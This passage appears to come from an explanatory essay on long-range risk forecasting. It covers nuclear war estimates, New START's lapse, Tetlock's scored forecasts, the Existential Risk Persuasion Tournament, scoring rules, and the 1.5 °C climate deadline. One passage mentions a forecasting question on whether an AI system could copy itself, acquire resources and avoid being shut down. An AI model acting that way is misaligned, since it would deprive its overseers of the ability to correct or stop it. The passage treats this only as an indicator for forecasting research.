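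Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler applied a similar method to false alarms. In 1979 American officers saw signs of a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a live warning system, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches. The researchers combined the rate of such alarms with the chance that leaders would believe one and launch, which is greater during a crisis. They estimated the chance of such an accidental war between the United States and Russia at between a few hundredths of 1% and about 7% a year.

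Close calls are also ambiguous evidence, because people can see them either as near disasters or as signs that safeguards worked. When Williams and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a nuclear weapon had gone off by accident before 2030, about half the specialists and 60% of the superforecasters raised their estimate of a later catastrophe. Around 15% lowered it, reasoning that the shock would make governments more careful.

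Surveys ask people for an estimate directly, without working through the steps. Williams and colleagues collect several of these surveys, and the table converts the results to yearly rates so they can be compared.

| Source | Event | Stated chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's specialists, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | 1% a year | 1% |
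| 50 security specialists, 2015 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 5% in 25 years | 0.2% |
| Specialists, 2024 | 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of a tenth of humanity | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% |

The highest rate is more than forty times the lowest. Much of that gap is reasonable, since a single attack is far likelier than a war that kills hundreds of millions, but some of it is not. The two groups of superforecasters gave nearly the same yearly rate, one for 10 million deaths and the other for about 800 million. Both can be right only if almost every war that killed 10 million people went on to kill about 800 million. Lugar's ten-year period ended without a nuclear attack, as did the 10-year and 25-year periods in surveys from 1988 and 1997 that asked about nuclear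 war. But a decade or two without an attack does little to show which of several low estimates was closest.

### The 2045 study

Williams and colleagues, of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, ran the largest of these surveys between March and August 2024. The 110 specialists needed at least five years' experience in nuclear policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The typical participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and gave written reasons for each forecast. A quarter of the specialists were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan, but very few came from eastern Europe or East Asia, so the survey included few people with inside knowledge of Russia, China or the Koreas.

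The median estimate was 5% for specialists and 1% for superforecasters, but estimates varied widely within both groups. The middle half of the specialists' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or roughly 0.05% to 1% a year, which puts Hellman's figure at the upper edge. The middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%. The median in a sample of 401 members of the public was 10%.

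Nobody can score these forecasts until 2045, so the researchers asked participants to guess what the median specialist would say. In some earlier work, people who were good at this were also good at forecasting. The third of specialists who guessed worst about the risk of catastrophe had a median forecast of 25%, against 2% for the third who guessed best. But the specialists who best guessed their colleagues' views on nearer events, such as Iran getting the bomb, tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe. These results conflict on whether to discount the highest forecasts, and the test may not work at all over twenty years.

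The study is more useful on what to do. Participants estimated how far each of six policies would cut the risk if governments adopted it:

| Policy | Cut in risk, specialists | Cut in risk, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis line linking all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Reviews by each state of how it might launch by mistake | 20% | 10% |
| Joint rules on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% |
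| Ratifying the full ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% |
| Ending the US president's sole power to order a launch | 10% | 3% |
| Treaty ending production of bomb material | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

The participants did not expect governments to adopt these measures. The median specialist gave the crisis line a 15% chance of being set up, rising to 25% if a nonprofit group had $500 million to spend on the effort. A few participants thought that ending the president's sole power to order a nuclear launch would raise the risk, because it would slow the American response and so weaken deterrence.

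Estimates like these allow a rough comparison of costs, which the Clock does not. The median specialist thought the crisis line would reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points. Raising its chance of adoption by 10 points would then have a 0.085% chance of preventing 10 million deaths, an average of 8,500 deaths prevented at about $59,000 each. The superforecasters' lower figures give about $625,000 each. American regulators commonly accept costs above $10 million per life saved, so the effort would meet that standard under either estimate, despite the fivefold disagreement about the risk.

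Williams and colleagues warn against using their results this way, partly because a war could kill far more than 10 million people, which would make the spending look even better. A more doubtful assumption is that $500 million would change the policies of nine governments, most of which do not answer to nonprofit groups.

### Whether the warnings moved governments

It is hard to find a government decision that resulted from a setting of the Clock. Mostly, government decisions moved the Clock. Its hands moved back in 1963, 1972, 1988 and 1991, each time because the superpowers had signed a treaty.

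Kennedy's dated warning has a somewhat better claim to have influenced policy. In March 1963 he said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. The test ban followed that summer, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But Kennedy already wanted a test ban when he gave the warning, so it may have done more to promote the policy than to cause it. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a clearer effect. Messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive, and within a year the two governments had installed a hotline.

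Probability estimates have reached policymakers less often, and sometimes in distorted form. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs put the chance of success at 30%. They told Kennedy it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly took that to mean the odds were good. Congress later ordered the National Academies to study methods of estimating the risk of nuclear war. Their 2023 report reviewed the methods but gave no estimate.

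### New START, a treaty with its own date

Arms control gives governments a different kind of date, because negotiators write the expiry into the treaty. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It ran for ten years from February 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five years. The deadline worked in 2021, when the two governments completed the extension two days before the treaty would have lapsed. From then on, both knew that the limits would end on 5 February 2026 unless they agreed on something new.

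Five years was a realistic time frame for negotiating a new treaty. The first START treaty had taken nine years, but New START took about one. However, Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same.

President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and the treaty lapsed with no successor under negotiation. He wanted a better deal that included China, but China has little reason to join because its arsenal is much smaller. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

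In the week New START lapsed, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

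The treaty's end has had no visible consequence so far, which helps explain why its date had so little effect. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that each side could roughly double its deployed warheads by loading stored ones onto existing missiles and bombers. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reports a Russian envoy's claim that Washington has confirmed it is ready to use this spare capacity.

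The 2024 study by Williams and colleagues has the only estimates of how much a successor to New START would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The 25 specialists surveyed thought it would cut the risk by a fifth, for example from 5% to 4%. They put the chance of such a treaty at 20%.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks. Their countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, but the Arms Control Association says it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

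## Long-range forecasts that were later scored

Many older long-range forecasts have already reached their target dates, unlike the 2024 estimates of nuclear catastrophe. Muehlhauser searched for these older forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know how far it could trust long-range forecasts. He concluded that he could learn very little from the ones he found.

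### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

Loose wording often made forecasts hard to score, as with the 1964 forecast of "general immunization". Another forecast from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Even a clearly worded forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right records. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources on city populations, but neither gave a figure for 2000, so the researchers had to estimate one. Few of the old forecasts came with a probability, either.

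The old studies also usually lacked a baseline, a simple method that a skilled forecaster ought to beat, such as assuming that nothing will change or that a trend will continue. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the forecasters were skilled or the questions were easy. The forecasters didn't have much reason to try hard, either. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organizers of even the best-known long-range studies never went back to check the results.

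In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock started the Expert Political Judgment project, which collected numerical probabilities on questions with clear answers. Most of the questions covered five years or less, but a few covered 25 years, and those could be scored in 2022.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Tetlock put the long-range questions to 13 people in 1988 and to 34 in 1997. Some were specialists who had studied nuclear weapons professionally or written about them, and the rest were highly educated generalists. They judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to test a nuclear weapon and openly declare it within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, and nine of its members specialized in that subject.

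India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. By 2022, nine of the 40 border questions had resulted in a change. Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores with two baselines. One gave every event a 0% chance, and the other gave every event a chance equal to the share of events that eventually happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

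| Topic and years ahead | Always 0% | Average known in hindsight | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

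On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 across all three periods and the generalists 0.057. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a gap that could be due to chance. Accuracy fell on both topics as forecasts reached further ahead, but the error grew two and a half times as fast for borders. How far ahead people can usefully forecast therefore depends heavily on the topic.

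The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came mostly from being better at telling countries apart, since both groups were well calibrated. Over 25 years, the specialists gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance above 50%, the event failed to happen 23% of the time, against 45% for generalists.

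In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues discuss two explanations. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when causes are regular but not obvious. Building a bomb takes a known set of steps, whereas borders move for many unrelated reasons. Etel Solingen, who studies why countries seek nuclear weapons, suspected that the generalists had assumed any threatened country would want a bomb. The generalists did give higher odds than the specialists to Japan and South Korea (10% against 5%) and to Taiwan (7% against 1%).

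Both groups thought Iran was about as likely as not to declare a bomb by the end of the period, but it did not. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had declared one, and the specialists kept their lead. They still led, but by less, when the team also assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran.

### How the odds grew with the window

If the chance of an event is 10% within five years and the risk stays constant, it is 19% within ten years and 41% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues did this calculation from each person's five-year answer and compared the results with the person's longer-range answers. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their odds too little for the longer periods. The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one thinks of. Proliferation specialists' answers came closest to the calculated odds.

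Another possibility is that the forecasters did not expect the risk to stay constant. Tetlock and colleagues doubt that this expectation would have been right for 1997 to 2022. Yet borders changed in 10% of the border questions within five years and in only 23% within 25, far short of the 41% that a constant risk would imply. The same pattern could also arise if each border's risk were constant, but a few unstable borders changed early and the rest were safe, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

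In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table gives the average answers and the constant yearly risk that would produce each one.

| Window | Proliferation specialists | Per year | Others | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
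| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The specialists' answers fit a steady risk of about half a percent a year, half of Hellman's estimate for full-scale nuclear war. The others gave 13% for ten years and 42% for a century, but at a constant risk, 13% over ten years would mean 75% over a century. Their mistake is probably smaller than it looks, because when people disagree about the yearly risk, their average estimate rises more slowly over long periods than a constant risk would, even if each of them does the arithmetic correctly.

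No one used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists scored better on this question as well. Their better score is weak evidence of skill, because anyone who gave lower odds would have beaten anyone who gave higher ones. The 50- and 100-year forecasts run until 2047 and 2097, and the two groups hardly differ on them.

### How much weight the results can bear

Only four specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997 gave the proliferation forecasts, and their lead depends on three countries, two of which the researchers counted in both years. Participants spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects because forecasters stood a chance on them, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period calm. The study shows that people can sometimes forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it gives little idea of how often.

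A flaw in the answer scale matters more for existential threats. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told them to round anything closer to 0% than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. A 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both became zero, though the difference matters greatly for a catastrophe.

### The 2022 tournament

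Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute designed a larger study to avoid some of these problems. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, both superforecasters and experts on particular threats. It had 172 questions, some to be settled within two years and others not until 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

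The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about artificial intelligence and least about nuclear war. People who were more worried about one threat also tended to be more worried about the others, which suggests that part of each estimate reflects a general view of how fragile the world is.

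The experts were also not a neutral sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in or worried about the subject.

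How a question is asked can affect forecasts more than who answers it. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction odds about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" than when they asked for percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the tournament had not tested this. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledges in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that nobody yet knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

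### Four months of argument

Neither side changed the other's views much, although both could earn money by being persuasive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think that people look for evidence that supports their view, and do so more freely when they won't be embarrassed by a result for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

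Participants gave more ordinary reasons. They argued in written comment threads, under usernames, with people they didn't know. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten most of the question by then.

A follow-up study makes poor discussion a less likely explanation for the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The typical estimate of that risk was 20% in one half of the group and 0.12% in the other. The participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgment, came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates barely converged.

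The researchers then asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of disasters that included the loss of half the world's population. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause one at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. So the two groups disagreed mostly about timing. The skeptics saw a serious but distant threat, which might justify a government doing similar safety research on a slower timetable.

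### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the third percentile of the tournament.

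Individual forecasters still failed to beat a formula that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and such formulas do well on both. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, which made it slightly better than the no-change formula but not the trend formula. Averaging had also helped in Tetlock's older data, most of all for 25-year forecasts, because people's random errors partly cancel out.

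The largest errors were about technology. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
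| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong, but both groups had expected slower progress. All four results came from one general advance in language models, so they count as closer to one large miss than to four.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide straight from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

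The organizers had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust, but for every threat, the correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk was close to zero. The test used only 38 questions covering three years, so it could easily have missed a modest link. A larger group of questions comes due in 2030.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

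A forecast of human extinction has a problem that waiting longer will not solve. Suppose the true chance is q and a forecaster states f. If someone could score both outcomes, the average Brier score would be

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²

which is lowest when f equals q, so the forecaster does best by being honest. But if extinction happens, nobody is left to work out the score. The only score anyone will ever record is f², for the case where humanity survives, and that is lowest when f is zero. Among surviving scorekeepers the person who called extinction impossible always wins, even if the true chance was one in three. Rode and Fischbeck noticed the same bias in records of failed apocalypses.

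Calibration is no easier to check. Testing whether someone's 1% forecasts come true 1% of the time takes many such forecasts, and even 69 independent ones give only an even chance of seeing a single event. Forecasts of a catastrophe that leaves survivors, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, can be scored, but there are still far too few cases. History also happens only once, so, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, nobody can know whether the risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

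### Intermediate questions

A partial substitute is to score forecasts of events that ought to come before the catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends choosing several early signs that are each closely linked to the long-run outcome but only loosely linked to one another, so that each answer adds new information. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a procedure in which experts draw a branching diagram of questions about such signs and estimate how much each answer would change the probability of the long-run outcome.

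The 22 people who disagreed about AI tried hard to find questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. Karger says the best of them, due by 2030, could be expected to close only about a twenty-fifth of the gap between the two groups. One promising question was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would have raised the skeptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. But they gave a "yes" only a 1% chance, so on average they expected the answer to change their estimate very little.

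### Harsher scores for ruling things out

Another remedy is the logarithmic score. It is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, and as with the Brier score, lower is better. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance and experts gave it 8.6%. Since it happened, they would get similar Brier scores, 0.95 and 0.84, but logarithmic scores of 3.77 and 2.45. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it penalizes forecasters most for dismissing a real danger, which is also when society has most to lose. They calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their proliferation specialists would have scored worse than the others on both measures, and by much more on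 the logarithmic one.

The logarithmic score doesn't help in the cases people usually have to judge, where the catastrophe has not happened. A 5% forecast then gets a penalty of 0.05 and a 1% forecast a penalty of 0.01, so the lower forecast still does better by a trivial margin. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to apply the infinite penalty for a forecast of 0%.

Some scholars want to penalize forecasters more for underestimates than for overestimates, because missing an existential threat is much worse than raising a false alarm. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reply that this would reward people for giving numbers they don't believe, and that forecasters would lose credibility once the public noticed. They would rather have honest estimates and let policymakers decide how much extra caution to apply. Their view seems right, given how badly unhedged warnings have fared,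 though it relies on officials taking a 1% risk seriously.

### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, score forecasts without waiting for the event. They divide skilled forecasters into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median answer. This gives results within days, even for a question about the next century. Williams and colleagues used a version of this method in their nuclear survey.

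Forecasters could all win under this method by settling on a lazy answer such as zero. Including at least one person who is sure to do the work, and telling the others so, guards against this. If the others also expect careful people to reach similar conclusions, their best strategy is to be careful too. Large teams that share information also help. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%, so a forecaster who knows the fact has good reason to use it.

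In an experiment on questions with known answers, people rewarded by reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those rewarded by an ordinary score, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues then had teams of superforecasters estimate how many deaths 13 American policies would prevent during the COVID-19 pandemic. The teams converged on a ranking of the policies, which the researchers thought still looked sensible in hindsight.

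This test would not catch a mistake that forecasters share, however, because they would still predict one another's answers very well. In the 2022 tournament, participants who were best at guessing others' answers gave lower odds of catastrophe and extinction from every source, but that alone is not a good reason to trust the lower figures. A superforecaster who guessed in 2022 that other superforecasters would give AI about a 2% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 would have earned almost full marks, even though the 2% forecast was badly wrong.

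## Climate: the 1.5 °C limit and the "twelve years" deadline

Scientists have forecast global temperature decades ahead and then measured it, so climate change is a better test of long-range dates than nuclear war is. The date people argue about most is the year the world will be 1.5 °C warmer than it was between 1850 and 1900. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost every government promised to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to keep it to 1.5 °C. Small island states pushed for the lower figure because rising seas could make some of them uninhabitable. Campaigners often call climate change an existential threat, and for those countries it may be one. For humanity as a whole, warming of 1.5 °C would do damage that governments wanted to avoid, but it is nowhere near enough to cause extinction.

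### How a range became a deadline

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, published *Global Warming of 1.5°C*. The report estimated that warming would reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. By 2017 people had warmed the planet by about 1.0 °C and were adding about 0.2 °C a decade, so the last half a degree would take about 25 years, until the early 2040s. The range allows for uncertainty in both numbers. The IPCC called it "likely", which it defines as a chance of at least two in three, so the true date could well fall outside the range.

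The panel also found that, to hold warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. At net zero, people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add. The year 2030, then twelve years away, was therefore both the earliest likely date for reaching the limit and a milestone for avoiding it.

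Journalists turned the report's range of dates for reaching 1.5 °C into a single deadline. On the day of the report, the Guardian's headline gave the world 12 years to limit a "climate change catastrophe". Dengler's *Dire New UN Climate Change Report Says Earth Has 12 Years*, in Discover magazine, gives the full range of 2030 to 2052 just below a headline that omits it. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people thought the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change. She later said that nobody should have taken this literally. That April, six months after the report, the Swedish campaigner Greta Thunberg told British politicians that, unless they made drastic changes, an irreversible chain reaction that would most likely end civilization as we know it would begin in 10 years, 252 days and 10 hours.

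### Objections to the deadline, and replies

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues argued in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019) that the IPCC had paved the way for this rhetoric and should take responsibility and openly challenge the deadline's credibility. Myles Allen, a physicist who had helped lead the writing of the 2018 report, also warned protesters against using the twelve-year deadline. He pointed out that the panel had not said catastrophe begins at 1.5 °C. Harm grows with each fraction of a degree, so action will still matter after 2030, but someone who believes that year is the last chance may conclude in 2031 that it is too late to bother or that the scientists were wrong.

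There had been earlier deadlines. When UNEP, the UN's environment agency, published its 2016 assessment, headlines said the world had three years to save the 1.5 °C target. In 2017 seven prominent scientists and officials wrote in Nature that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions rose or even stayed level after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) looked back at that essay when its 2020 deadline arrived and asked what anyone was supposed to do next. Emissions fell that year because of the pandemic but soon recovered.

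The 2017 deadline has proved fairly accurate. Emissions did not begin a lasting decline after 2020, and UNEP now accepts that warming will exceed 1.5 °C, at least temporarily. But nothing visible happened in 2020 when the world missed the deadline, so it was as easy to dismiss as earlier failed forecasts of apocalypse.

Defenders of the twelve-year deadline mostly concede that it was wrong as a forecast. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, call it "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". The best argument for the deadline is that any chosen temperature limit has a last date by which cuts must begin, because a coal plant that opens this year may run for forty years and carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. That argument justifies a deadline for meeting a limit, but not the claim that disaster follows when the deadline passes.

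### The carbon budget, turned into years

Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, whenever people emit it. Scientists can therefore work out how much more the world can emit before it reaches a given temperature, and they call this amount the remaining carbon budget. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, calculate it like this:

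1. Human activity warmed the world by 1.24 °C on average over 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26 °C before 1.5 °C.
2. They set aside 0.10 °C for future changes in other pollutants, such as methane, which leaves 0.16 °C.
3. A thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause about 0.45 °C of warming, so 0.16 °C corresponds to about 355 billion tonnes.
4. They subtract the 213 billion tonnes that people have emitted since the middle of that decade, and 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost.

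About 135 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide remained in the 1.5 °C budget at the start of 2026, though the published figure is 130 billion because of rounding at intermediate steps. The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, 130 billion tonnes would last 3.1 years, until early 2029.

That date is for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Because the warming per tonne is uncertain, better odds require a smaller budget. The table shows the budgets from Forster and colleagues divided by 42 billion tonnes a year.

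| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 1.5 °C (billion tonnes) | Runs out in | Budget for 2 °C (billion tonnes) | Runs out in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 340 | 2034 | 1,800 | 2068 |
| 33% | 210 | 2031 | 1,310 | 2057 |
| 50% | 130 | 2029 | 1,050 | 2051 |
| 67% | 80 | 2027 | 860 | 2046 |
| 83% | 30 | 2026 | 690 | 2042 |

In January 2026, a scientist could have used the same data to say that the world had eight years left or eight months. The choice between the two figures is political because it depends on how much risk people will accept, but headlines seldom include the odds.

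An error of a tenth of a degree in the estimate of warming so far would change the budget by about 220 billion tonnes, more than five years of emissions. Forster and colleagues add that the budget could be 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller depending on how far people cut other pollutants. That is more than the whole budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

Revisions can therefore cut the time remaining by more than the time that has passed. The carbon budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C was 500 billion tonnes at the start of 2020 and has since shrunk by 370 billion, though people emitted only about 250 billion. Over the past year, however, the estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes despite another 42 billion of emissions, so the date on which the budget runs out moved a year later. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*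 (2026) explains that the estimate held steady because human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected.

The newest figures come from a separate group, the Global Carbon Project. In November its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* put the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes and this year's emissions at a record 43.3 billion. At that rate the budget would last about three and a half years. Fossil fuel emissions fell slightly from 2025, partly because war with Iran disrupted oil supplies, but peat fires and forest loss in Southeast Asia more than offset the drop.

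At the 2018 rate of emissions, the IPCC's carbon budgets that year would have lasted about 10 years for a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5 °C, and 14 years for an even chance. Twelve years was a fair summary of those figures, although the slogan came from a different calculation.

### Where warming stands in late 2026

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) puts the world at 1.46 °C above the 1850–1900 average in 2023, 1.55 °C in 2024 and 1.43 °C in 2025. WMO's *State of the climate in 2026* (2026) gives 1.47 °C for January to September, before the full effect of a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures. The European climate service Copernicus considers it virtually certain that 2026 as a whole will exceed 1.5 °C and expects the 2023 to 2026 average to do so too, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed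 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). In *The first month above 2C* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reports that November was 2.05 °C above the baseline, and that none of the previous 1,042 months in the record had reached 2 °C.

None of this means that the world has broken the Paris limit, which scientists take to refer to a long-term average, usually over twenty years. An average centred on 2026 will not be complete until about 2036. To avoid waiting, Forster and colleagues estimate the warming that people have caused, leaving out natural swings such as El Niño. They put it at 1.37 °C in 2025, rising by 0.27 °C a decade. At that rate it would reach 1.5 °C around 2030, or between about 2028 and 2032 given the plausible range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C a decade. Uncertainty about the present level matters more. Their range for 2025 is 1.1 to 1.7 °C, so human-caused warming may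 already have passed 1.5 °C.

The best estimate for reaching 1.5 °C is now at the early end of the range that the IPCC gave in 2018, mostly because of revised estimates of past warming rather than faster warming since then. Forster and colleagues now put human-caused warming in 2017 at 1.12 °C, up from the panel's 1.0 °C, and the rate in the 2010s at 0.26 °C a decade, up from 0.2 °C. With those numbers, the panel's simple calculation would have given about 2032 instead of the early 2040s.

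In October UNEP called passing 1.5 °C "imminent and unavoidable". Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even the lowest warming path the agency still thinks possible peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century, then falls.

The outlook for 2100, though, has improved. For more than a decade, many studies relied on a scenario called RCP8.5, or its successor SSP5-8.5, in which coal use grows enormously and the world warms by more than 4 °C by 2100. Authors often presented it as business as usual. The researchers who design scenarios for the next generation of climate models have dropped it as implausible because solar and wind power have become so cheap. UNEP now expects current policies to lead to 2.8 °C of warming.

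Katz-Rosene (2026) points out in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that carbon dioxide emissions are running above all the main scenarios in the new set, including the one named "High". This year's peat fires may explain some of the excess. The old scenario was dropped because of its assumption that coal use would multiply by 2100, and a small difference in 2026 is weak evidence about that.

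### How past projections have done

In 2020 Hausfather, Henri Drake, Tristan Abbott and Gavin Schmidt checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched later observations within the margin of error.

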